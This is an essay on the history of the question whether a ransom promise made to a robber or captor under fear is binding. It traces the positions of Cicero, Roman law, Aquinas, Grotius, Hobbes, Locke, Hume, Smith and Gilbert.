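# Is a ransom promised to a robber binding? Hobbes on covenants made from fear

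## Promises to pirates and robbers before Hobbes

A ransom promise is a promise to pay a captor later in return for release now. Lawyers, theologians and philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether the freed captive has to keep it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known answer in *Leviathan* (1651), that fear does not void such a promise. Several of the main distinctions in the dispute are much older than his book.

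In the basic case, a robber stops a traveller on an empty road and threatens to kill him. The traveller has no money with him but promises to bring some the next day, and the robber lets him go. Should the traveller still pay once he is safe at home and the robber can no longer threaten him?

That "should" covers three questions. The legal question is whether a court would treat the promise as valid. The moral question is whether the traveller owes the robber the money, whatever a court would do. The question of rationality is whether paying serves the traveller's own ends now that the danger is over. The answers can differ. A court may refuse to enforce a debt that an honest person would still pay, and a traveller who owes nothing may be wise to pay anyway if he has to use the same road next month. The older writers deal mostly with law and morals, and they often don't distinguish between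 the two.

The case is hard because the robber carries out his side of the agreement first. Philosophers call him the first performer, and they call the traveller, who is trusted to follow, the second performer. The robber gives up his only bargaining power by letting the traveller go, so the traveller already has what he wanted when his turn comes to pay. If the traveller had instead handed over a purse at knifepoint, he might later ask how to get it back, but he would have no promise to keep.

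### Cicero on pirates and lawful enemies

In *De Officiis* (On Duties; 44 BC, English translation 1913), the Roman statesman Cicero lists cases in which a just man may break his word. For example, an advocate may miss a day in court because his son has fallen dangerously ill, since keeping the appointment would do him more harm than it would do his client good. Cicero also includes promises extorted by intimidation or obtained by fraud (1.32). He thinks everyone can see that these do not bind, and he gives no other argument for the moral claim. He notes that the praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil justice at Rome, annuls most of them by edict.

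On that rule the traveller owes nothing. Yet a few pages later Cicero writes that a person who promises something to an enemy under pressure of circumstances must keep his word (1.39), and his example is a man in a far worse position than the traveller. The Carthaginians captured the Roman general Marcus Atilius Regulus in the First Punic War and sent him to Rome under oath to return unless the senate gave back certain noble prisoners. Regulus advised the senate to refuse, because the prisoners were good young officers and he was old. The senate agreed, and he went back to Carthage against his family's wishes. According to Cicero, his captors killed him by depriving him of sleep.

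Cicero returns to the story in Book III (3.99–115) and gives the arguments of Regulus's critics. Some argue that Regulus had no divine anger to fear, or that torture is a worse evil than a broken oath. The objection that bears on ransom comes at 3.103, where critics argue that an enemy extorted the oath by force, and that what is extorted by force ought not to bind. Cicero himself gives nearly the same rule in Book I.

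Cicero replies directly, "As if force could be brought to bear upon a brave man!" (3.110). This is a poor argument, because if nobody can force a brave man, then brave men never give extorted promises, and the rule in Book I protects only cowards. His explanation of oaths is better. Someone who swears calls a god to witness, but the duty to keep the oath rests on justice and good faith, not on fear of punishment, so it makes no difference that the gods are never angry.

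Cicero's argument rests mainly on a distinction at 3.107–108 between a lawful enemy and a pirate. Regulus had sworn to a lawful enemy, a state with which Rome was in declared war. Romans recognised legal ties with such an enemy even while fighting it, including the fetial code, the sacred law governing declarations of war. As evidence, Cicero cites the aftermath of the defeat at the Caudine Forks, where Roman commanders made peace with the Samnites without authority from the senate and people. To repudiate the peace, Rome handed the commanders over to the Samnites. A pirate has no such standing. Cicero calls him the common enemy of everyone and says there ought to be no pledged word or mutual oath with him. On this view, a captive who promises pirates a price for his life and never delivers it commits no fraud, and no perjury even if he swore to pay.

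Cicero mixes this with another claim, that perjury means failing to do what one swore to do in the understanding that it ought to be done. He quotes a line of Euripides about a tongue that swore while the mind did not. Taken alone, the line would let anyone escape any oath by a private reservation, which Cicero plainly does not want. After the battle of Cannae, Hannibal sent ten Roman prisoners to the senate under oath to come back if they failed to arrange an exchange. One of them immediately slipped back into the camp, pretending to have forgotten something, and later claimed that he had "returned" and was free. In the version Cicero takes from the historian Polybius, the senate sent the man back to Hannibal in chains, and Cicero calls his cunning folly. Read charitably, Cicero's use of Euripides assumes that nobody could think payment was due to a pirate, so his point about the swearer's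 mind depends on his point about the pirate's status.

Cicero's distinction therefore has little to do with coercion. Regulus faced torture, while a pirate's captive might face nothing worse than a long wait. The distinction depends on whether the two parties have a law in common, and one of Cicero's own examples is hard to fit with it (3.112). The tribune Marcus Pomponius was prosecuting Lucius Manlius when Manlius's son came to Pomponius's house at daybreak, drew a sword and threatened to kill him unless he swore to drop the suit. Pomponius swore, told the people why he had to stop, and kept the oath. The son was a fellow citizen, not a pirate or a foreign enemy, and what he did looks like extortion. Cicero tells the story to praise an age that took oaths seriously. He does not say how it fits with Book I, or whether a robber on a Roman road counts as a citizen like young Manlius or as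 an outlaw like the pirate.

Cicero thinks it was rational for Regulus to go back. Nothing dishonourable can be to a person's advantage, he argues, so Regulus lost nothing that mattered. This argument will persuade only readers who already share his view of what is good for a person. Cicero also records that the senate had a more practical reason for refusing to ransom eight thousand of Hannibal's prisoners, even for a small sum. It wanted Roman soldiers to learn to win or die. Polybius reported that Hannibal lost heart when he heard of the refusal.

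### The Roman remedy and the oath to God

The praetor's edict survives in the Digest, the collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. The study *Metus in the Roman law of obligations* (*metus* means fear, and in law duress) quotes its opening: "I will not hold valid what has been done under duress." Despite this wording, a promise made under duress still existed in law. Early Roman lawyers usually judged an act only by its outward form, as du Plessis explains in an account of compulsion in Roman law, so a promise made in the proper form counted even if the promiser had a sword at his throat. Praetors later gave the victim a defence if the extorter sued him, a way to have the transaction reversed, and an action of his own against acts done from fear. The jurist Paulus expressed the older idea in a famous phrase, saying that a man whom fear had driven to accept an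 inheritance would have refused if free, but did will it under compulsion. On this approach the traveller's promise to a robber counted as a promise, but the robber would lose if he sued for the ransom.

A court could deal with a debt to a robber more easily than with an oath, which for a Christian writer made God a party to the promise. Thomas Aquinas discussed such oaths in the thirteenth century, in the article of his *Summa Theologiae* entitled *Whether an oath has a binding force* (II-II, 89.7). He considers the objection that some oaths evidently do not bind, since popes release people from oaths they swore under compulsion. Aquinas replies that such an oath creates two obligations. Compulsion cancels the one owed to the extorter, because a man who uses force deserves to have the promise broken. The obligation to God remains in conscience, and the swearer should lose money rather than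 violate it. On this view, popes who release people from these oaths are relaxing a real obligation for a just cause.

Aquinas adds that the swearer may go to court to recover what he has paid, or report the matter to his superior, even if he swore to do neither, because such an oath would work against public justice. The traveller therefore owes the robber nothing if he merely gave his word. If he swore, he must deliver the money, but he may immediately start proceedings to get it back. The robber has no claim of his own in either case. Cicero agrees with Aquinas about the promise but not about the oath, since he releases the captive even when he swore.

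### Grotius: a valid promise that the robber must give up

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius treated the problem in much more detail in *De Jure Belli ac Pacis Libri Tres* (1625; English translation 1925). He asked what natural law requires, meaning the rules that hold between people apart from any state's legislation. He starts from the premise that consent given from fear is still consent. In *On Promises*, the eleventh chapter of Book II, he contrasts fear with error. A man who believes that his son is dead may promise his estate to a nephew. If the son turns out to be alive, the promise lapses, because the man made it only on the supposition that his son had died. A frightened promiser has made no such mistake. Following Aristotle, Grotius compares him to people who throw their goods overboard in a storm. They would keep the cargo in fair weather, but given the storm they choose to lose it.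 The traveller likewise knows what he is promising and what he will get in return.

The comparison has an obvious gap, since the robber is to blame for the threat and nobody is to blame for a storm. Grotius accepts this difference but does not think it makes the promise invalid. He holds instead that anyone who obtains a promise by causing unjust fear, even slight fear, must release the promiser on request, because he has wrongfully caused a loss and must make it good. The traveller is therefore morally obliged to pay the ransom, and the robber is morally obliged to cancel it. This closely resembles the Roman arrangement, except that release depends on a duty of the robber's conscience instead of a remedy from the praetor.

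For a lone traveller who did not swear an oath, the two obligations nearly cancel out, and Grotius reaches almost the same result as Cicero. The difference appears when someone else makes the promise. In Book III, chapter 19, Grotius considers a person who promises brigands a ransom to free a captive friend. Grotius holds that this person must pay, because he made the bargain freely and the fear was not his. This is hard to accept, because a threat against a friend or a child can move a person as strongly as a threat against himself, and kidnappers count on it. But it follows from the theory: if consent makes the promise valid, and only the promiser's own unjust fear gives him a claim to release, then the person who promised the ransom has no such claim.

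In the same chapter, Grotius breaks openly with Cicero. He argues that enemies are still human, and that anyone who has the use of reason can acquire a right from a promise. Pirates lack the special legal standing that nations grant each other in declared war, but they do not need it, because natural law already covers them. He supports this with Roman examples. Pompey ended much of the war against the pirates by promising them their lives and somewhere to live, and Augustus paid the brigand Corocotta the reward for his own capture when Corocotta gave himself up. These cases show that Romans sometimes kept promises to outlaws, but they are weaker evidence about ransom, because Pompey and Augustus were bargaining from strength and were not under threat.

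Grotius then gives a better argument for Cicero's conclusion than Cicero did. Where no state has jurisdiction, anyone may punish a serious criminal. A criminal who may lose his life as punishment may also lose his property and his rights, including the right to have a promise kept. So the traveller can withhold the ransom as a penalty. Aquinas's remark that the extorter *deserves* a broken promise rests on much the same idea.

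Grotius answers that whoever bargains with a robber, knowing him to be a robber, has already waived the penalty, because otherwise the bargain would have no effect. He cites the Spartan tyrant Nabis, who told a Roman general reproaching him with tyranny that "whatever I am, I am the same that I was" when the two made their alliance. The reply works well against the general, who had chosen his ally freely, but it is less secure against the traveller, who bargained because the alternative was death. Treating his bargain as a waiver assumes, as the argument from the storm did, that consent from fear has its full effect.

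Even where the promise is valid, the traveller owes nothing if the robber does not let him go, since each side's performance is a condition of the other's. An oath adds a duty to God that fear does not remove. On this point Grotius agrees with Aquinas against Cicero, and he is stricter than some writers who had allowed a captive to pay the money and immediately take it back. The duty to God is personal and does not pass to the swearer's heirs. Other nations will not punish a person who breaks a promise to a brigand, sworn or not, because they hate brigands enough to overlook it.

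The rule is different in a declared war. A promise made to an enemy during the war, or to end it, is binding even if unjust fear produced it, and the promiser has no right to be released. Grotius argues that if the losing side could plead fear, no peace treaty would hold and wars would never end. He makes an exception for kinds of terror that nations do not accept even in war, such as the threat of rape. He also insists that the rule is a convention among nations and does not make the extortion just. A victor who extorted a promise through an unlawful war cannot honourably keep what he gained by it unless the other side freely consents again. Grotius thus keeps Cicero's distinction between the lawful enemy and the pirate, but uses it to decide whether the captor must release the captive from his promise, whereas Cicero used it to decide whether the captive owed anything.

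## Hobbes's argument that a promise made from fear is binding

Hobbes agrees with Grotius that a person who promises out of fear still consents. But Grotius also held that the robber must release his victim from the promise, because he wrongfully caused the fear. Hobbes cannot accept that duty, because he starts from the state of nature, where no common power enforces agreements. The robber wrongs nobody there, so he owes his victim no remedy.

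### The thief and the hundred pounds

Hobbes first took up the case in *The Elements of Law* (1640, I.15.13). A man in fear of death promises to pay a thief a hundred pounds the next day and not to expose him. Hobbes sees no reason why an act done from fear should be less binding than one done from greed, since both motives make the act voluntary. He adds that people accept peace treaties and laws from fear of death, so neither would have any force if that fear cancelled consent. And if a prisoner of war were not bound by his promise, his captor would do better to kill him than to let him go and look for his ransom.

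In *De Cive* (1642, English version 1651) Hobbes keeps the robber, the hundred pounds and the promise not to prosecute (II.16). He also keeps the point about laws, and remarks that a captor would be a fool to trust a captive whose promise did not bind. Instead of the comparison with greed, he gives a general rule that promises bind when the promiser has received some benefit and both the promise and the promised act are lawful. A man may lawfully give his own money to anyone, even a thief, to save his life, so he may also promise it. Both books make an exception where the civil law forbids payment.

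Hobbes's points about treaties and prisoners show that people would be worse off if captives could not bind themselves. That is a reason to want such promises to bind, but it does not explain how a promise made at knifepoint gives the robber a claim. The explanation has to come from the claims about voluntariness and benefit, which Hobbes relies on in *Leviathan*. There he drops the sum of money, the promise of silence and the remark about the foolish captor, and moves the point about government to a later chapter. He also starts with the state of nature and ends with the thief as a special case.

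### The argument in Leviathan

The argument is one paragraph of chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, but it depends on the definitions before it. Hobbes starts with the right of nature, which is each person's liberty to use his own power, as he judges best, to preserve his life. Anything might help with that, so in the state of nature the right extends to everything, "even to one anothers body". A captor in that state therefore has as much right to kill his captive as the captive has to escape.

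A person can give up part of this liberty by transferring a right. For Hobbes, someone transfers a right by showing, through some voluntary sign, that he will no longer stand in the way of a particular person who wants to use it. He is then obliged not to hinder that person. Hobbes calls hindering him an injustice and compares it to contradicting oneself in an argument, because the giver is undoing what he voluntarily did. A contract is a mutual transfer of rights. It becomes a covenant when one party delivers his side now and trusts the other to deliver later.

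In a ransom promise, the captor gives the captive his life, and the captive is to give money or service in return. Hobbes then needs only the premise that payment is lawful, and in the state of nature no law forbids it. Hobbes holds that whatever people may lawfully do without being obliged to, they may also lawfully covenant to do out of fear. He adds that they cannot lawfully break a covenant they have lawfully made, so the captive is obliged to pay.

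The first principle may mean that a frightened person does nothing wrong by making the promise, which hardly anyone would deny, or that he makes a valid covenant, which is the point in dispute. Hobbes needs the second meaning, but the lawfulness of paying does not establish it, since merely talking about doing a lawful act often creates no obligation to do it. The argument therefore depends on the earlier claim that a person transfers a right by a *voluntary* sign, and on Hobbes's view that a sign given from fear is still voluntary.

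### Enemy, prisoner, prince and thief

Hobbes applies the argument to four cases. In the first, I promise an enemy in the state of nature a ransom or service in exchange for my life, and every step of the argument holds as stated.

The second is the prisoner of war, who has to pay his ransom only if his captor has trusted him to pay it. In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that captives in prison or chains have no obligation, and may justly break out and even kill their master. A soldier who asks for quarter has not yet secured his life, because the victor has only put off deciding what to do with him. The obligation begins when the victor trusts his word and lets him go about freely. So a captive who promises a ransom but stays locked up owes nothing.

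The third case is a weaker prince who accepts a disadvantageous peace because he fears a stronger prince. Princes have no common power above them, so they deal with each other as individuals do in the state of nature, and the weaker prince must keep the peace unless a new and just cause of fear arises. A peace is less secure than a ransom because the stronger prince has to go on not attacking, while a captor has finished his part once he frees the captive. The stronger prince's larger army doesn't excuse the weaker prince from the treaty, since it was there when he agreed, but a new build-up on the border might.

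The fourth case is the thief, which Hobbes sets in a commonwealth rather than the state of nature. Even there, he writes, I must pay a thief the money I promised, "till the Civill Law discharge me." Hobbes asks whether the captor trusted the captive and whether any law forbids the payment, and none of the four cases depends on Cicero's distinction between a lawful enemy and a pirate.

### Suspicion and self-defence

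Hobbes's rule about suspicion does not release the captive from his promise. Under that rule, if neither party performs at once and no common power stands over them, the covenant is void "upon any reasonable suspition". The rule protects whoever must perform first, since without enforcement he would give an enemy an advantage with no assurance of getting anything back. In a ransom the captor has already performed first. The captive has his life and liberty, so he cannot complain that the other side may fail to deliver.

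The traveller also cannot plead the fear that made him promise. Hobbes holds that only something arising after the covenant can void it, such as a new fact or a new sign that the other party will not perform. He reasons that a cause that did not stop a man from promising should not stop him from performing. He says this about doubts over the other party's good faith, but it applies equally well to the fear of death, which was there from the start. But suppose the traveller later learns that the robber plans to kill him at the handover. He cannot have given up the right to protect his life, so he need not go. He would probably still owe the money, because Hobbes says that when a covenant becomes impossible to carry out, it still binds a person to its value, or to an honest effort.

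Hobbes holds that a promise not to defend oneself against force is always void, whether or not the promiser was afraid. People give up rights voluntarily, and whatever they do voluntarily, they do for some good to themselves. Nobody can gain anything by letting someone kill him, so no words count as giving up the right to resist. In *De Cive* Hobbes adds that a person threatened with death cannot help resisting, and no one can be obliged to do the impossible (II.18). He also points out that states bring criminals to punishment in fetters or under guard, which would be unnecessary if the criminals' promises not to resist could bind them.

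For Hobbes, a captive can validly promise, "If I do not pay, kill me," but not, "If I do not pay, I will not resist when you come to kill me." If he defaults, the robber does him no injustice by attacking, and he does the robber none by fighting back. The second promise is void because of its content, so Hobbes can protect a frightened person's vital interests without treating fear as a defect in consent. The same reasoning seems to limit what a captive can promise as ransom. Hobbes says that people give up rights to secure their lives and the means of living tolerably, so a captive who promised away the food he needs for the winter could argue that he had transferred nothing.

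### Submission to a conqueror

Hobbes was more interested in obedience to sovereigns than in promises to robbers. In chapter 20 he describes two ways a state can begin. In the first, people who fear one another agree to set up a sovereign. In the second, they submit to a conqueror because they fear him. Hobbes thinks both sovereigns have the same rights. People act from fear in both cases, and if fear voided covenants, "no man, in any kind of commonwealth, could be obliged to obedience." In his view, the conqueror's right comes from the promise of the defeated rather than from the victory itself. They agree to obey in return for life and liberty, which makes their promise a ransom promise in which they owe service instead of money.

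The question was practical in 1651. Parliament had defeated the king's side in the English Civil War and executed Charles I in 1649, and his supporters had to decide whether they could submit to the new government. In *A Review, and Conclusion*, at the end of *Leviathan*, Hobbes complains that people have not learned from the wars when a subject becomes obliged to a conqueror. He answers that an ordinary subject may submit once the enemy's guards and garrisons control his means of living, because his old sovereign no longer protects him. A soldier must wait until the old army can no longer support him. Anyone who submits is bound, since "a contract lawfully made, cannot lawfully be broken," which is almost the same wording Hobbes had used about the ransom.

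This may give the ransom doctrine only limited support, because a narrower rule could void just those promises that the recipient himself extorted. An agreement among frightened equals would survive that rule, since none of them obtained it by threatening the others, and only the conqueror would lose his claim. Hobbes could answer that the rule still condemns nearly every government, since he writes in *A Review, and Conclusion* that hardly any state began in a way that an honest person could defend. But a reader who doubts that conquest creates any duty to obey will accept that result, as Locke later did.

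The comparison between a conqueror and a robber is also looser than Hobbes makes it sound. In chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, he says that a subject's obligation lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect him. The conqueror therefore keeps providing protection in return for obedience, while the robber provides nothing after the release, even though the traveller's debt continues. One could think that people ought to obey a conqueror who keeps the peace without thinking that anyone owes money to a robber.

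### Aristotle's cargo

Hobbes also writes in *Of the Liberty of Subjects* that "Fear and liberty are consistent". He defines liberty as the absence of external obstacles. A man who throws his goods into the sea for fear the ship will sink does so "very willingly", and could refuse. A man who pays a debt only because he fears prison also acts freely, since nobody stopped him from keeping the money.

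Hobbes's example of throwing cargo overboard in a storm comes from Aristotle, as Grotius's did. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (III.1), Aristotle discusses it alongside the case of a tyrant who holds a man's parents and children and orders him to do something base. He calls such actions mixed, but more like voluntary ones, because they are worth choosing at the time. Hobbes had gone further in *The Elements of Law*, where he called throwing the goods overboard entirely voluntary. He held that only the hardness of the choice was involuntary, because the winds caused it.

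In *Prisoner, Sailor, Soldier, Spy* (2024), the political theorist Daniel Luban argues that Hobbes took a surprising amount of his view of coerced agreements from Aristotle, whom he attacked on much else, and that he considerably reworked his theory between the early books and *Leviathan* to accommodate it. Luban also defends the view, arguing that it withstands the most common objections and is politically better than the alternatives Hobbes's critics left behind. In an interview with Alexander Collin, he connects it with the American legal realist Robert Hale, who saw coercion everywhere in economic life. If Hale was right, nobody can neatly separate free bargains from coerced ones, and Hobbes was sensible not to try.

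Luban also says in the interview that Aristotle treats voluntariness as necessary for praise and blame, but not as the most important test in judging an action. This counts against Hobbes. The sailor's act is his own, and we can ask whether he acted well, but Aristotle's example does not show that a similar act gives someone else a right against him, which Hobbes's argument requires.

Hobbes has an answer to the objection that troubled Grotius, that a robber is to blame for his threat and a storm is not. In the state of nature nobody has yet promised not to attack, so the robber breaks no covenant and commits no injustice. He is therefore morally like the storm, except that one can make an agreement with him. This answer is consistent, but it makes the ransom argument only as plausible as the claim that people without a government may do anything to each other.

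### What moves the freed captive to pay?

Hobbes says that nothing is easier to break than a man's word, and that the bonds people make by promising get their strength "from Feare of some evill consequence". The traveller promised because he was afraid, but now that he is safe, that fear no longer gives him a motive to pay. Hobbes mentions one other possible motive for keeping a promise, pride in not needing to break one's word, but thinks it too rare to count on.

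Hobbes returns to the problem in chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, which opens with the law that people must perform their covenants. There he imagines a "Foole" who says there is no justice. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that we may call breaking them unjust, but asks why breaking one should be against reason when it benefits the person who breaks it.

Hobbes says that his reply covers the case in which one party has already performed, which is the freed captive's situation. He argues that we should judge an action by what the agent could foresee, so a breach that happens to turn out well may still have been foolish. He also argues that in a state of war nobody can survive by his own strength, so everyone needs allies. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so. Others would then accept him as an ally or keep him as one only by mistake,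 and he cannot reasonably stake his life on their making that mistake.

This is a good argument against deserting one's allies, but a weaker one for keeping a promise to a robber. The traveller's neighbours may never hear of the promise, and if they do, they may decide that he breaks only extorted promises and still accept him as an ally. Hobbes does reject such exceptions. He notes that some people allow breaking faith with heretics or with those who don't keep faith themselves, and replies that a fault serious enough to cancel a covenant should have prevented anyone from making it. But that reply is about whether the covenant is valid, and doesn't show that the neighbours would shun the traveller. David Gauthier later rebuilt Hobbes's reply to the Foole around a person's dispositions, partly because the original depends so much on what other people find out.

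Whether this matters depends on what Hobbes means by obligation, which scholars have long disputed. On the traditional reading, the laws of nature are maxims of self-interest, and a person is obliged to keep a covenant because keeping it helps him survive. A captive who could default at no risk would then have no obligation to pay, and the moral question about ransom would become the question of whether paying is rational. A. E. Taylor rejected this reading in *The Ethical Doctrine of Hobbes* (1938). He argued that Hobbes asks two separate questions, why I ought to behave as a good citizen and what could induce me to do so if knowing my duty is not enough. On his account, fear is an answer only to the second. Taylor and Howard Warrender both found the answer to the first in God's commands.

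Brian Barry, D. D. Raphael and Bernd Ludwig proposed a compromise, which Daniel Eggers criticises in *Liberty and contractual obligation in Hobbes* (2009). They accept that the laws of nature are prudential, but hold that a covenant creates an unconditional moral obligation simply because the person freely gave up a right. On this reading, the captive owes the ransom even if nobody will ever know. Ludwig thinks Hobbes reached this position clearly only in *Leviathan*. Eggers argues that, of Hobbes's books, *Leviathan* gives the least support to an obligation independent of self-interest. The early books sometimes explain obligation by saying that a promiser has finished deliberating and so has lost his liberty to do otherwise, but Hobbes relied on this idea less and less.

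The passages on ransom fit Eggers's account of the change. *De Cive* says that a promise made for a benefit received is the last act of deliberating, and that "where Liberty ceaseth, there beginneth Obligation" (II.10). The corresponding passage in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* says only that the promiser must have intended the right to pass, since otherwise the other party would not have performed first. Hobbes had good reason to drop the older explanation, because a traveller who gets home safely can start deliberating again. But he never mentions the captive's future advantage in the ransom paragraph. He argues there from the exchange and from what is lawful, which is easier to reconcile with Barry and Raphael. The prudential reading makes better sense of the reply to the Foole, but it supports a weaker conclusion about ransom than the one Hobbes states.

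### A thief inside a state

In chapter 15, Hobbes writes that covenants become valid only once there is a civil power able to enforce them, although he says in chapter 14 that a ransom promise is valid in the state of nature. He is most likely thinking in chapter 15 of covenants that neither side has yet performed, since he has just been discussing these and a few paragraphs later separates them from covenants that one side has performed. But his sentence makes no exception for covenants that one side has performed.

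In chapter 20, Hobbes explains how the civil law can release the traveller inside a state. If the law forbids what he promised, there was never a covenant, because he had no right to promise it. A promise to hide the thief from the authorities is therefore void wherever the law requires people to report thieves. If the law allows payment, the promise is valid and the traveller owes the money until the sovereign's courts acquit him, whereas Grotius left the release to the robber's conscience. Hobbes counts the acquittal as the thief's own act. Every subject, including the thief, has authorised whatever the sovereign does, so when the sovereign cancels the debt, the thief has in effect forgiven it.

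This solves the practical problem in any state with a law on duress, but it doesn't explain why the traveller owed anything before the judgment. In the state of nature, the captor had a right to kill and gave it up, which made the bargain a mutual transfer of rights. A thief who lives under a government has already given up that right. He therefore gives up no right when he spares the traveller, so by Hobbes's definition the two have not made a contract.

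One could argue that the traveller and the thief are briefly back in the state of nature, because the law cannot protect the traveller on an empty road. This explains why the traveller may promise anything to save his life, but it does not give the thief back his right to kill, because the thief has not lost the law's protection.

Without a contract, the traveller's promise looks like the promise of a gift, and Hobbes says that a bare promise to give something tomorrow does not bind. But he makes an exception for a man who offers a prize for a race. The man must give the winner the prize, because he should not have let the runners compete if he didn't want them to rely on his words. Hobbes could say the same of the traveller, who let the thief rely on his promise and release him. However, the man with the prize was free to hold no race, whereas the traveller would have died if he had kept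 silent. Hobbes would reply that the traveller also had a choice and made it voluntarily. Inside a state, the case for holding the traveller to his promise then depends entirely on the claim that he chose voluntarily, because the captor's natural right no longer supports it.

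## Does coercion cancel the moral obligation? Locke, Hume and later philosophers

Hobbes could treat the captor as blameless because he thought people without a government have a right to everything. The English philosopher John Locke rejected that premise. He held that a law of nature forbids people to attack one another, so a robber does wrong whether or not a government exists to punish him.

### Locke on robbers and conquerors

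Locke discusses forced promises in the chapter on conquest in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He imagines a robber who breaks into his house, holds a dagger to his throat and makes him seal deeds conveying his estate (section 176). Locke says the deeds give the robber no title, and that an unjust conqueror who forces people to submit gains none either. The conqueror's rank and the number of his followers can only make the crime worse. Locke writes as if everyone agreed that extorted promises do not bind, although Hobbes had argued the opposite in three works.

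Locke argues in section 186 that such promises "bind not at all". Someone who takes my horse by force must return it, and I may take it back. Likewise, someone who forces a promise from me must release me from it, or I may release myself. Grotius had also held that the robber must release the promiser, but Locke's traveller does not have to ask for release. The comparison fits badly with the claim that the promise never bound, since a robber who had gained nothing would have nothing to return. Locke avoids this difficulty in his other argument, which is that the law of nature creates obligations only through its own rules. It therefore cannot oblige anyone through a breach of those rules, and extortion is a breach.

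Locke does not deny that the victim acts voluntarily in Hobbes's sense. In his example, a man with a pistol pointed at him takes out his own purse and gives it to the thief, yet the thief gets no right to it. It is hard to see, then, how the thief could have a right to money the man only promises him. Hobbes's only good reply is that in the state of nature the thief may keep the purse as well.

Locke mainly objects to using forced consent to justify governments. Hobbes had warned that if fear voided covenants, no subject would have to obey, a conclusion he considered absurd. Locke accepts that conclusion for any government that rests on force alone, so Hobbes's warning does not persuade him. He holds that a conquered people may throw off their rulers until they have freely consented to be ruled, and gives the Greek Christians under Turkish rule as an example (section 192).

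Locke's claim covers only promises extorted "by force, without right". He thinks people who fight an unjust war forfeit their lives, and that a just conqueror has absolute power over them whether or not they promise anything. He does not settle here whether a man who has forfeited his life could bind himself by promising a ransom for it.

### Hume's surgeon and robber

The Scottish philosopher David Hume used the robber to answer the more general question of where the obligation of promises comes from. In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), he argues that it comes from a human convention. He imagines two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Both would gain by helping each other, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so both lose their harvests. Promising solves the problem because people who use the agreed form of words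 and then fail to perform will not be trusted again. Hume therefore holds that self-interest is the first reason to keep a promise, and that moral disapproval of promise-breaking comes later, through education, politicians and a concern for the public interest.

Hume argues against the view that a promiser creates the obligation by an act of will. He thinks this is impossible because obligations depend on feelings of approval and disapproval, which nobody can change by deciding to. As Rachel Cohon explains in *Hume on Promises and the Peculiar Act of the Mind* (2006), he thinks that anyone who regards promise-keeping as a virtue independent of convention must assume that such an act exists.

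Near the end of the section, Hume compares a promise made to a robber with one made to a surgeon. A dangerously wounded man who promises a surgeon a reasonable sum to cure him has to pay, but most people think that a man who promises money to a robber does not. Both men promise because they are afraid of dying, and Hume says that force "is not essentially different from any other motive of hope or fear". If the promiser's will created the obligation, the two promises should bind equally. Since they don't, Hume concludes that our moral feelings about them rest entirely on public interest and convenience. Pomona College's *Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes, counts this among his better arguments that promising is conventional.

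Hume agrees with Hobbes that a frightened person still makes a choice. Hobbes infers from this that the promise to the robber binds. Hume instead starts from the ordinary judgment that it does not, and infers that a voluntary choice cannot be enough to make a promise binding.

A rival explanation is that the robber created the danger and the surgeon did not. Locke could say that a voluntary promise binds unless the recipient wrongfully forced it from the promiser. That would distinguish the two cases without appealing to public interest, so Hume has refuted only the theory that the promiser's will is sufficient by itself. Hume could answer that the wrong in robbery is conventional too, because he also explains property by convention. This works for the theft but less well for the threat to kill, since he counts humanity among the natural virtues.

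We can test the two explanations by changing the details of the surgeon's case. If the surgeon stabbed the man himself and then offered to treat him for a fee, the promise would surely not bind. Both explanations give that result, Hume's because the public has no interest in encouraging surgeons to wound people, and the rival because the surgeon caused the danger. If a stranger stabbed the man and the surgeon was just passing by, both imply that the fee is due. But if an innocent surgeon demands the dying man's whole estate, the rival explanation implies that the promise binds, since he did not create the danger. Many people would doubt that. Hume can say that the public is better off if surgeons cannot charge such prices, and his own example mentions only a "competent sum". So who caused the danger seems to matter, but it cannot be the only consideration.

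Hume's explanation also has a weakness, because he does not say how breaking promises to robbers serves the public interest, and it might not always do so. Hobbes thought that captors would kill their prisoners if ransom promises did not bind, whereas others reply that keeping such promises encourages robbery. If public interest decides the matter, the traveller's obligation depends on which effect is larger, and it could differ between a peaceful country and one at war.

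Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), took an intermediate view of a traveller who promises money to a highwayman. Smith thought that, as a matter of justice, the highwayman plainly has no right to make the traveller pay. But he held that a man of honour would give the promise some regard, depending on the circumstances and especially the sum. It would be absurd for the traveller to ruin his family to keep his word to a thief, yet Smith thought that breaking such a promise always brings some dishonour, even when there is good reason to break it. Smith is describing something that the traveller owes to his own character more than to the robber. It is not much like a debt, which does not lapse when it is large.

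More than a century later, Henry Sidgwick wrote in *Methods of Ethics* that it was still "much disputed" how far promises obtained by force are binding, and he thought common sense gave no clear answer.

### Gilbert: a forced agreement is still an agreement

Many recent philosophers have held that coerced agreements do not bind, and some that they are not agreements at all. Margaret Gilbert rejects both claims in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation* (1993). One argument for the second claim is that agreements must be voluntary. Gilbert answers it by comparing two ways of getting a woman called Betty to sign a contract. In the first, a trickster hides the text and Betty thinks she is giving him an autograph. In the second, someone points a gun at her and she decides to sign. Betty fails to agree only in the first case, the same contrast between error and fear that Grotius had drawn.

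Gilbert's own theory is that an agreement is a joint decision. Suppose Mike and Jane agree that he will walk the dog at three and she will feed it at five. Once each has openly expressed willingness to accept this plan together with the other, they share a single commitment. A person can cancel her own decision by changing her mind, but neither Mike nor Jane can cancel the joint decision without the other. Each therefore has a reason to act that does not depend on his or her own will, which Gilbert calls an obligation. Coercion does not remove this obligation, because it comes from the structure of the agreement, whatever the agreement is about and whatever led people to make it.

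Gilbert applies this to Ben, who agrees to marry Emily while Emily's father points a shotgun at him. The agreement obligates Ben, but the father may have no moral right to hold him to it. In another example, Emily agrees at knifepoint to sit still while an intruder ransacks her house. Gilbert says that Emily may have a moral duty to escape as soon as he leaves the room. An agreement still obligates a person who has better reasons to break it. In this article Gilbert deliberately leaves open whether to call that obligation moral, though she suggested in earlier work that it is not.

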